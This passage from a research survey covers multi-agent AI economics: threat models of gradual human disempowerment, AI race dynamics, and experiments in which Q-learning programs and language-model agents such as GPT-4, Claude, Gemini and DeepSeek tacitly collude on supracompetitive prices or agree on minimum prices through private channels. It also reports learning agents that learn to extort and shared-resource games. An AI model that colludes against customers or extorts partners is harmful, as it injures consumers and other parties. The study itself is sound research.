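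1. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people across most mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex jobs.
2. Competition forces firms to switch. A firm that waits for a human to approve each decision falls behind. Firms can also copy AI systems cheaply, while employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules.
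3. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the switch harder to reverse.
4. Wages, which have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, fall towards zero as a share of the total. Households have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want.
5. AI systems make more of the decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment.
6. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies have less need to keep citizens happy. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so voters find it harder to undo the earlier steps.
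7. People lose the ability to direct the economy. They may still live comfortably, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, they can't afford food, land or energy.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the third step with radiology. Junior doctors who train on scans already marked by an AI learn to notice what it marks, while senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise. If the hospital later wanted to stop using the AI, it might have nobody who could replace it.

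The fourth step is the easiest to challenge. People without wages can still have incomes if they own shares in AI companies or if governments redistribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this could keep people comfortable, but they think the redistribution would have to be unprecedented. They also doubt that people would keep much influence over the economy.

A calculation illustrates both this point and the objection to Critch. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and each earns 10% a year. One pays half its profits to its human owners and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first company is about 11 times its original size and the second about 117 times. The company that serves people then controls only about 9% of their combined wealth, although its owners are about 11 times as rich as when they started.

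This disempowerment is relative, and becomes absolute only if the things people need rise in price faster than their incomes. If the price of land rose in line with the two companies' total wealth, it would be about 64 times higher, and the owners could afford less than a fifth as much land as before. Governments could prevent this by reserving land for people or by taxing reinvested profits, so the argument depends heavily on the sixth step, in which governments stop serving their citizens.

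That step is also the hardest to test, because no government has yet been in this position. Some states already live on oil money and neglect their citizens, but others with plenty of oil remain democratic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues on different grounds, pointing out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. A long pause in progress, or a crisis that frightened voters early enough, would give people time to respond.

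AI Impacts objects more broadly to arguments from competition, arguing that no known case of this kind of competition has come close to wiping out humanity and that AI could improve some of these situations. For example, it says that knowing more about who is ahead can calm an arms race, since the race depends on some doubt about who will win.

### Races between AI developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take. More care slows a team down but raises the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much it minds losing.

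Suppose there are n teams, their skills are random numbers between 0 and μ, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is. In equilibrium, the winner's AI is safe with probability μ/(ne), or with certainty if that number is above 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team can afford to take care only in proportion to its lead. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, since with any more care the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. Setting both μ and e to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

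| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely because each team becomes less likely to win. A team's care matters only if that team wins, so it gains less from being careful, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before. Knowing where rivals stand raises the risk on average, because leads are usually small and a team takes less care when it knows a rival is close behind. AI Impacts's argument still holds when one team knows it is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

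However, having more teams can be safer if each team knows only its own skill and barely minds losing, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can take more care without losing. In that version of the model, five teams are safer than two if e is below about 0.09. Reducing hostility between developers may therefore matter as much as reducing their number.

Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 looks a lot like that of the model's leading team, which can take little care when its lead is small. Semafor reported in February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

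In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk also endorsed the call. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

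These calls are consistent with the model. With two teams and nobody's skill known, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both take full care, so even selfish teams would support a slowdown that bound everyone. But they have no way to stop a rival from promising to slow down and then racing ahead. Outside evaluators could help by reporting whether each company was keeping its promises. Judging by the model, though, they could make the race more dangerous if they also revealed how close it was.

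## Pricing experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Pricing experiments, unlike most theories of self-interest, don't assume that agents already know their best strategy. Researchers give each program the goal of earning as much as possible for one seller, let the programs set prices over many rounds, and see whether customers end up paying low or high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that the results also matter to courts, because US law has fought price-fixing for over a century by banning secret deals, and programs may be able to keep prices high without making any deal.

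### Bertrand competition

CORE Econ's three firms could charge only $4 or $2, but in Bertrand competition sellers can name any price. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 to make, and every customer buys from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $4, one of them can charge $3.99 and take the whole market. The other then charges $3.98, and so on, until the price is about $1 and there is no profit left. If they compete only once, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to about what the product costs to make.

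Products usually differ a little in quality or location, so a seller that charges more than its rival still keeps some customers. The one-shot Nash price is then somewhat above cost. Economists call any price above the one-shot Nash price supracompetitive.

As with the three firms, sellers who meet repeatedly have a reason not to undercut. Suppose the two could earn 10 per round between them at the monopoly price. If they share the customers, each earns 5. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost all of the 10 once, but its rival then prices at cost for ever and neither earns anything again. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a seller values a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the price high is worth

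5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5/(1 − δ),

which is at least 10 if δ is at least one half. With n sellers, each gets only 10/n per round, and δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four sellers.

More generally, let C be what a seller earns per round while prices stay high, D what it earns in the round when it undercuts, and N what it earns per round afterwards. Keeping the price high pays if the discount factor δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). A program that changes its prices every day usually meets this condition, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth 0.9997 of a dollar today.

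Sellers who keep prices high in this way, without any agreement or communication, are engaging in tacit collusion. But two very patient sellers can also stay at the competitive price forever, or at almost any price in between. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict which of these prices a particular learning process will reach.

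### Q-learning sellers

The most influential experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and keeps its results in a table. The table has a row for every combination of prices the sellers might have charged last round and a column for every price the program could charge now. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the entry it used:

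new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this round + δ × highest entry in the next row).

The learning rate α controls how far one result can move an estimate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old entry is 5, the program earns 0.34 and the highest entry in the next row is 6. The new entry is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 5.7), or about 5.16. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in its current row. It also tries random prices, often at first and less often over time.

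The sellers' products differed slightly. The share of customers who bought from seller i at price pᵢ was

exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)].

Here a is the products' quality, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how much customers care about things other than price. With a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1 per unit, the formula gives these benchmarks for two sellers:

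| | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the one-shot Nash price | 1.47 | 0.223 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 0.337 each |
| One undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as it can | 1.66 | 0.412 for that seller |

The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price is therefore (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. A program with a discount factor of 0.95 easily meets this requirement.

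Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits had risen from the Nash level towards the monopoly level:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

An index of 0 means that sellers earn what they would in one-shot competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to cooperation. This punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the calculation above, and nobody had programmed it. A program could learn it because the table has separate rows for when both programs charged a high price and when the rival had just undercut it. The finding held when sellers differed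 in costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and when the researchers added various kinds of uncertainty.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that the programs needed about a million rounds to learn, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. Learning was this slow partly because a program can't learn to collude while its rival is still experimenting. A rival that picks prices at random doesn't punish anyone, so the best response is to earn as much as possible now. The paper also found that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster.

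The table also becomes unmanageable as markets grow, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. With 20 possible prices and a memory of one round, the table needs 8,000 entries for a seller with one rival and 64 million for a seller with four.

A firm could train its pricing program in a simulation before using it, but the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market. The survey also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Calvano and colleagues' experiment is therefore best read as a demonstration that self-interested learners can find collusion unaided, not as a model of how shops set prices in 2020.

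### Good strategy or bad learning

High prices can also result from a failure to learn. If a program never tries undercutting in the right circumstances, it won't learn that undercutting is profitable. In 2023, the economists Abada and Lambin attributed the seemingly collusive prices of Q-learning programs to this kind of poor exploration. The survey cites another study in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough didn't collude at all.

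Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen. In their model, each firm experiments for a limited time and then always charges the price with the highest entry in its table. Suppose two firms' tables start with all zeros, and both firms happen to charge 1.90 in every experimental round. The entry for 1.90 rises while all the others stay at zero, as if undercutting would earn nothing. When the experiments end, both firms charge 1.90 forever, although neither has threatened or punished the other.

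Their proof gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome, but the bound counts only that one lucky sequence. If each firm chooses among 20 equally likely prices, the chance that both pick 1.90 in the first round alone is 1 in 400. We therefore can't tell from the theorem how often real experiments end this way. The theorem applies equally to low prices, so the same firms could get stuck at the competitive price if they happened to try it.

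Chica and colleagues also show that some tables produce a true punishment strategy, in which any price cut triggers a lasting return to low prices. This strategy is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough, whereas always charging a high price is not, because the rival could undercut without being punished.

Calvano and his co-authors later called collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it, and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Customers pay the same either way, but a more thorough learner will bring prices down only if the collusion is spurious. If it's genuine, the learner will discover that undercutting starts a price war and leave prices where they are. The punishments in the original experiment are good evidence that the collusion there was genuine. Without a test for punishment, a high price could be either kind, and *Online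 Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns regulators that supracompetitive pricing is a broader category than collusion.

Many other learning algorithms end up competing. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard ones in every possible pairing, including each against itself, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were at the competitive price or within about one price step of it. The clearest exception involved UCB, an algorithm that picks prices that have done well or that it hasn't tried much. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum, probably because copies with little randomness try the same prices at the same time and so rarely learn what undercutting would earn.

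Some pricing algorithms provably compete with each other. A learner has no "swap regret" if, over a long run, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one price with another every time it charged the first. Two sellers who always charged $4 would both have swap regret, since each would have earned more at $3.99. When two learners without swap regret compete for the same customers, their average profits fall to at most the margin from a single step on the price scale. However, the calculation assumes that the rival's past prices would have stayed the same. A seller that expects retaliation has good reason to ignore swap regret, so the proof doesn't cover programs that anticipate a rival's response.

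Competition can take as long to appear as collusion did. Sellers that learned only from their own profits typically took 600,000 rounds to settle at low prices, and some took ten million. Sellers that also used their rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned did so within 10,000 rounds.

### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training on the market before it starts setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and wrote short notes to itself for later rounds. The researchers told each agent in everyday language to maximize long-run profit, without giving it the demand formula, mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival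 was a computer. The agents could not exchange messages.

Prices rose well above the Nash level within a few dozen rounds, and the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both produced supracompetitive prices, but profits came close to the monopoly level under the first. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about collusion, and a regulator would find nothing illegal in either.

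The agents' notes often warned against price wars, particularly under the first version. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's notes with ones from another run that advised avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then charged substantially more. Notes about undercutting had the opposite effect. This experiment is much better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It doesn't show why the model tries to avoid price wars, and Fish and colleagues don't claim to know what in its training is responsible.

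The agents also responded to a rival's low price by cutting their own prices for several rounds, then gradually raised them again. This resembles the punishments that the Q-learning programs took a million rounds to develop. The results persisted when the researchers added random changes in demand, gave one seller a better product, used different pricing programs for the two sellers or told the agents to discount future profits. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, also charged prices above the competitive level.

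Fish and colleagues compare their agents with human managers. In a separate study, managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their competitors and overestimated how much they would gain. If language models follow the same pattern, more capable models may collude more readily.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents, each paying the same wholesale price and told to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

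Without any direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but competition also produces identical prices when sellers have the same costs. The post doesn't give price levels or the number of runs, so it's hard to tell how much customers lost. It suggests that the agents matched prices so easily because copies of one model tend to make the same choices in the same situation.

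### Sellers with different goals or information

If similarity makes collusion easy, differences between sellers might prevent it. Keppo and colleagues tested this in the same simulated market with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. They told "patient" agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" ones to consider only the current round. In another test, both agents were patient, but one couldn't see its rival's past prices.

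Theory predicts that either difference will weaken collusion. A seller with a discount factor of zero has nothing to lose from a price war next round. A seller that can't see its rival's prices may not notice when the rival undercuts it. If it notices with probability ρ, the rival needs a discount factor of at least

(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

to keep its own price high. In the example with a monopoly profit of 10, this is 1/(1 + ρ). It rises from one half to two-thirds if the seller notices only half of all price cuts. If it never notices any, collusion is impossible.

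Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The table shows average prices, which are 1.47 at the Nash benchmark and 1.92 under monopoly.

| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with full information | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

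The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. In one run, the agent without price data held its price at about 1.60. The other tried raising its price to 1.65, got no response and switched to undercutting at 1.55. But the 22% price rise in the top row understates the initial problem. Two sellers would have a profit index of about 0.9 at a price of 1.80, nearly as good for them as a monopoly, and still about 0.5 at 1.62.

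Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between GPT-5 mini sellers weaken collusion, because prices fell when a patient seller was paired with a short-sighted one. Profits suggest otherwise, since the lower prices brought the pair closer to what a profit-maximizing cartel would do. Two identical patient sellers charged so much that they drove customers away. At their average price the profit index would be only about 0.14, compared with about 0.97 at a price of 2.00. These results come from only five runs of each kind. They also show that GPT-5 mini was poor at maximizing profit, since patient pairs priced too high and short-sighted pairs, which should have charged 1.47, charged barely more than cost.

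A difference in model size had little effect on prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size, prices still reached 1.78, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held its price fairly steady, and the smaller one learned to stay close to it. But a language model paired with a Q-learning program didn't reach a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. The Q-learning program had trained against a copy of itself, and the language model couldn't steer its jumps between prices.

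Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every result with the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the correct Nash price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Average price reached | Rise above Nash | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
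| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

(For five sellers, the price is the lowest one in the final round.)

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, as economists would expect, but less than the published figures of 11% and 3% imply. Five sellers still charged 15% more than they would in one-shot competition.

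### Four models in one market

The sellers in most of these experiments used copies of one model, but real competitors may buy models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' market, under instructions like those that produced the highest prices for Fish and colleagues. The study ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times and measured the results over the last 50 rounds. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

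The consumer index in the table is 1 if customers do as well as at the Nash price and 0 if they do as badly as under a monopoly.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Consumer index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
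| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean low prices. The four GPT sellers' prices usually drifted to around 3.00, where most customers buy nothing, so sellers and customers both lost. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have in one-shot competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A genuinely self-interested optimizer wouldn't make this mistake, which left customers worse off than a competent cartel would have.

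Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were in the mix mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before these two models almost stopped adjusting. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices. The market with one seller of each kind was far more competitive than the single-model average. This was the only effect of mixing that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and only on one of the two tests used.

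The freezing also casts doubt on the idea that threats hold these prices up. After the 30th round, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. A rival could therefore usually have undercut them a little without provoking a price cut in the next round. That looks more like spurious collusion than the steady retaliation Fish and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models and different numbers of sellers.

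In the market DeepSeek shared with Gemini, the DeepSeek sellers undercut the Gemini sellers, charging an average of 1.79 against 1.85. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Economists have long known this pattern from human markets, where a price leader keeps the price up and its followers charge slightly less and take more of the customers. A court that penalized the highest-priced seller would often be targeting the one that gained least from the high prices.

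The results also allow a rough calculation that the paper doesn't make. Suppose one company chooses the model for two of the sellers and a rival company chooses for the other two. The table shows the first company's profit index for each choice:

| First company uses | Rival uses Gemini | Rival uses Claude | Rival uses DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
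| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

GPT is never a company's best choice. The best reply to Gemini is Claude, and vice versa, so the only stable pairing is Claude with Gemini. That pairing is the most collusive of the eleven markets, and customers do as badly in it as under a monopoly. Some of the gaps between models are small, and new versions could easily reverse them. Still, regulators may not be able to rely on a variety of models to protect customers, because the companies choose the models and will pick whichever earn them the most.

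### How often the model sets prices

Bichler and colleagues found that the same language models can collude or compete depending on how a firm uses them to set prices. In one arrangement, which Fish and colleagues also used, the model sets a single price each round after reading the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Two such agents kept prices high even when their products were identical and the cheaper seller got every customer. Most standard algorithms had competed rather than colluded in that kind of market.

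In the other arrangement, the model runs only once every 25 rounds. It reads a summary of its own recent profits and assigns a probability to each possible price, and a simple program draws prices from that distribution until the next update. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. This is probably due in large part to the summary, which leaves out the rival's prices. An agent that sees those prices each round can recognize an attempt to keep them high and join in, but one that sees only its own profits learns that its high prices sold badly and tries lower ones.

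This contradicts any general claim that language models collude. Consulting a language model every round leads to higher prices than consulting it every 25 rounds, but it also costs the firm much more. For low-value goods, the saving from consulting it less often could outweigh the gain from higher prices.

Prices in some mixed pairs settled into a cycle. An agent that named a price every round kept it high, while a rival with the other kind of output learned to charge just under it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raised it again. Both sellers charged more than cost throughout.

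Bichler and colleagues also tested whether a firm would gain by switching to a language model. Against standard algorithms that learn only from their own profits, the language models earned more, mainly because they adapted quickly and undercut rivals that were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that made full use of the rival's prices. The first language model in a market of slow-learning algorithms can therefore lower prices, and its success gives the other sellers a reason to adopt one too.

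### What simulated markets leave out

All of these markets use a formula to simulate customers, who see every price at once and respond immediately. They don't bargain, stock up during a sale or stay loyal to a shop. Costs usually stay fixed, so sellers don't have to coordinate on a new price when materials become more expensive. In a real shop, sales could drop because a rival has cut its price or because bad weather kept customers away, which should make cheating harder to detect and collusion harder to sustain. This last difference may matter less than it seems, because both Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues added some randomness and still found high prices.

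Every simulation also fixes the number of sellers, which removes one of the main checks on high prices. Suppose two sellers charge 1.80 and earn 0.33 each per round. According to the demand formula, if a newcomer entered with an equally good product at 1.60, it would earn 0.29 and each existing seller's profit would fall to 0.17. The existing sellers might respond by competing, which would lower all three prices to 1.37 and each seller's profit to 0.12. A newcomer whose rent and wages came to 0.15 per round would then lose money, so it would stay out if it expected this response. Pricing software that reacts within minutes makes the response easy to predict.

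A newcomer might also use the same kind of agent as the existing sellers and join them in keeping prices high. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, customers paid an average of 2.00 with three sellers and 1.80 with two. By the demand formula, customers were worse off with three sellers, even counting the benefit of an extra product.

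## Experiments with shared resources and conflicting tasks

Cooperation among sellers usually harms customers, but most people want agents that share a lake, a server or a codebase to cooperate, because they might otherwise fight or use up the resource. Researchers studied this problem first with learning algorithms and later with language models.

### Fighting over apples

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a single move, but outside such games, agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect, and one may be harder to learn than the other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces two simple video games to study this.

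In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. Each player learned from its own score using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table used in the Q-learning pricing programs with a neural network. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when rivals were removed for a long time.

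Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful players from the plentiful games with aggressive ones from the scarce games, in every combination. The average scores gave them the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: R for each of two peaceful players, P for each of two aggressive players, and, in a mixed pair, T for the aggressive player and S for the peaceful one. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets no time alone with them.

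In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and each scores more if they are close together at the capture. Larger neural networks made players more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped players learn the harder strategy in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. More capable agents may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on the task.

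In both video games, more patient players defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes time now and benefits the player only later. In repeated pricing games, by contrast, sellers who care about the future have more to lose from a price war.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

The agents in Gathering treated their rival as part of the environment and did not account for the fact that it was also learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), a 2018 paper by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, introduced agents that account for their opponent's learning.

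Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can influence what the other agent learns.

Suppose two agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating then costs an agent 1 point and gives the other 3. Agent B cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, and agent A in a fraction ky, so k measures how fully A returns the favour. Their average scores are:

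- A: 1 + 3y − ky
- B: 1 − y + 3ky

If A is an ordinary learner, it treats y as fixed and lowers k to raise its own score. Once k falls below one-third, B scores less by cooperating than by defecting, so it learns to stop cooperating, and both end up with 1 point per round. If A were learning-aware, it would be just as selfish, but it would foresee B's response and keep k higher. If k is 1, B learns to cooperate every time and both get 3 points per round. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned to reward cooperation with cooperation, while ordinary learners mostly defected.

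A can do even better by exploiting an ordinary learner. If k is 0.4, B still gains slightly by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate every time. A then gets 3.6 points per round and B only 1.2. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that learning-aware agents learn this kind of extortion. But when two of them play each other, each can influence the other's learning, which pushes both towards cooperation. Their agents could use a long record of a partner's past play to work out how it was learning.

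These results come mainly from small two-player games. The same skill could also harm outsiders, since two learning-aware sellers would have reason to teach each other to keep prices high.

### Language models sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and then the agents see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. The other two versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

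Five agents can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock, or 120 tons each over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20. But as in the lake with ten fishers, an agent can still gain by taking one extra ton, because this leaves two fewer tons the next month and the agent's equal share of that loss is only 0.4 tons.

The table shows the five models that ever made the resource last the full year, averaged over 15 runs across the three versions.

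| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |

Eight other models in the main comparison never managed it, and most of them used up the resource in about a month.

Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor foresight. Groups lasted significantly longer when a hint in the prompt told the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The researchers call this universalization, moral reasoning based on the question "what if everybody did that?" But the hint also gives the agents the sustainable limit, so it may help them with arithmetic rather than moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the hint from its version of GovSim because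 the hint gives agents the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

Letting agents talk to each other also reduced overuse by 21%. Models that were better at working out what other agents believed tended to keep the resource going longer, although this could reflect their greater general ability.

A selfish goal made matters worse in another test. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it.

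Later work has been more encouraging. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the universalization prompt, while smaller ones needed it. The openly available DeepSeek-V3 was among the best performers, and in mixed groups it could influence the weaker GPT-4o mini to behave more as it did. However, the researchers repeated the original tests only three times per setting and used only the fishing version, which Piatti and colleagues had found to be the easiest.

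In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents could also write their own rules for the fishery. When fish were abundant, this added 22.5 percentage points to the chance that all five agents survived. The advantage disappeared under severe scarcity. The experiment's design made this likely, because the catch alone could no longer feed five agents, so no fishing rule could save everyone unless the group had savings. Longer reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each helped somewhat.

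Published tests with GovSim do not include the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3, all more than a year old. The best current models may score considerably higher.

### Paying into a common fund

In a public goods game, agents decide how much to contribute instead of how much to take. Suppose five agents have $10 each, and the organizer doubles whatever they put into a common fund and divides it equally among them. A contribution of $1 returns $2 to the group but only 40 cents to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20, but a self-interested agent that plays only once would contribute nothing.

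Some versions let players give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't contribute. This can make free-riding unprofitable, but it creates a second dilemma, because players who leave the punishing to others still benefit from the better behaviour.

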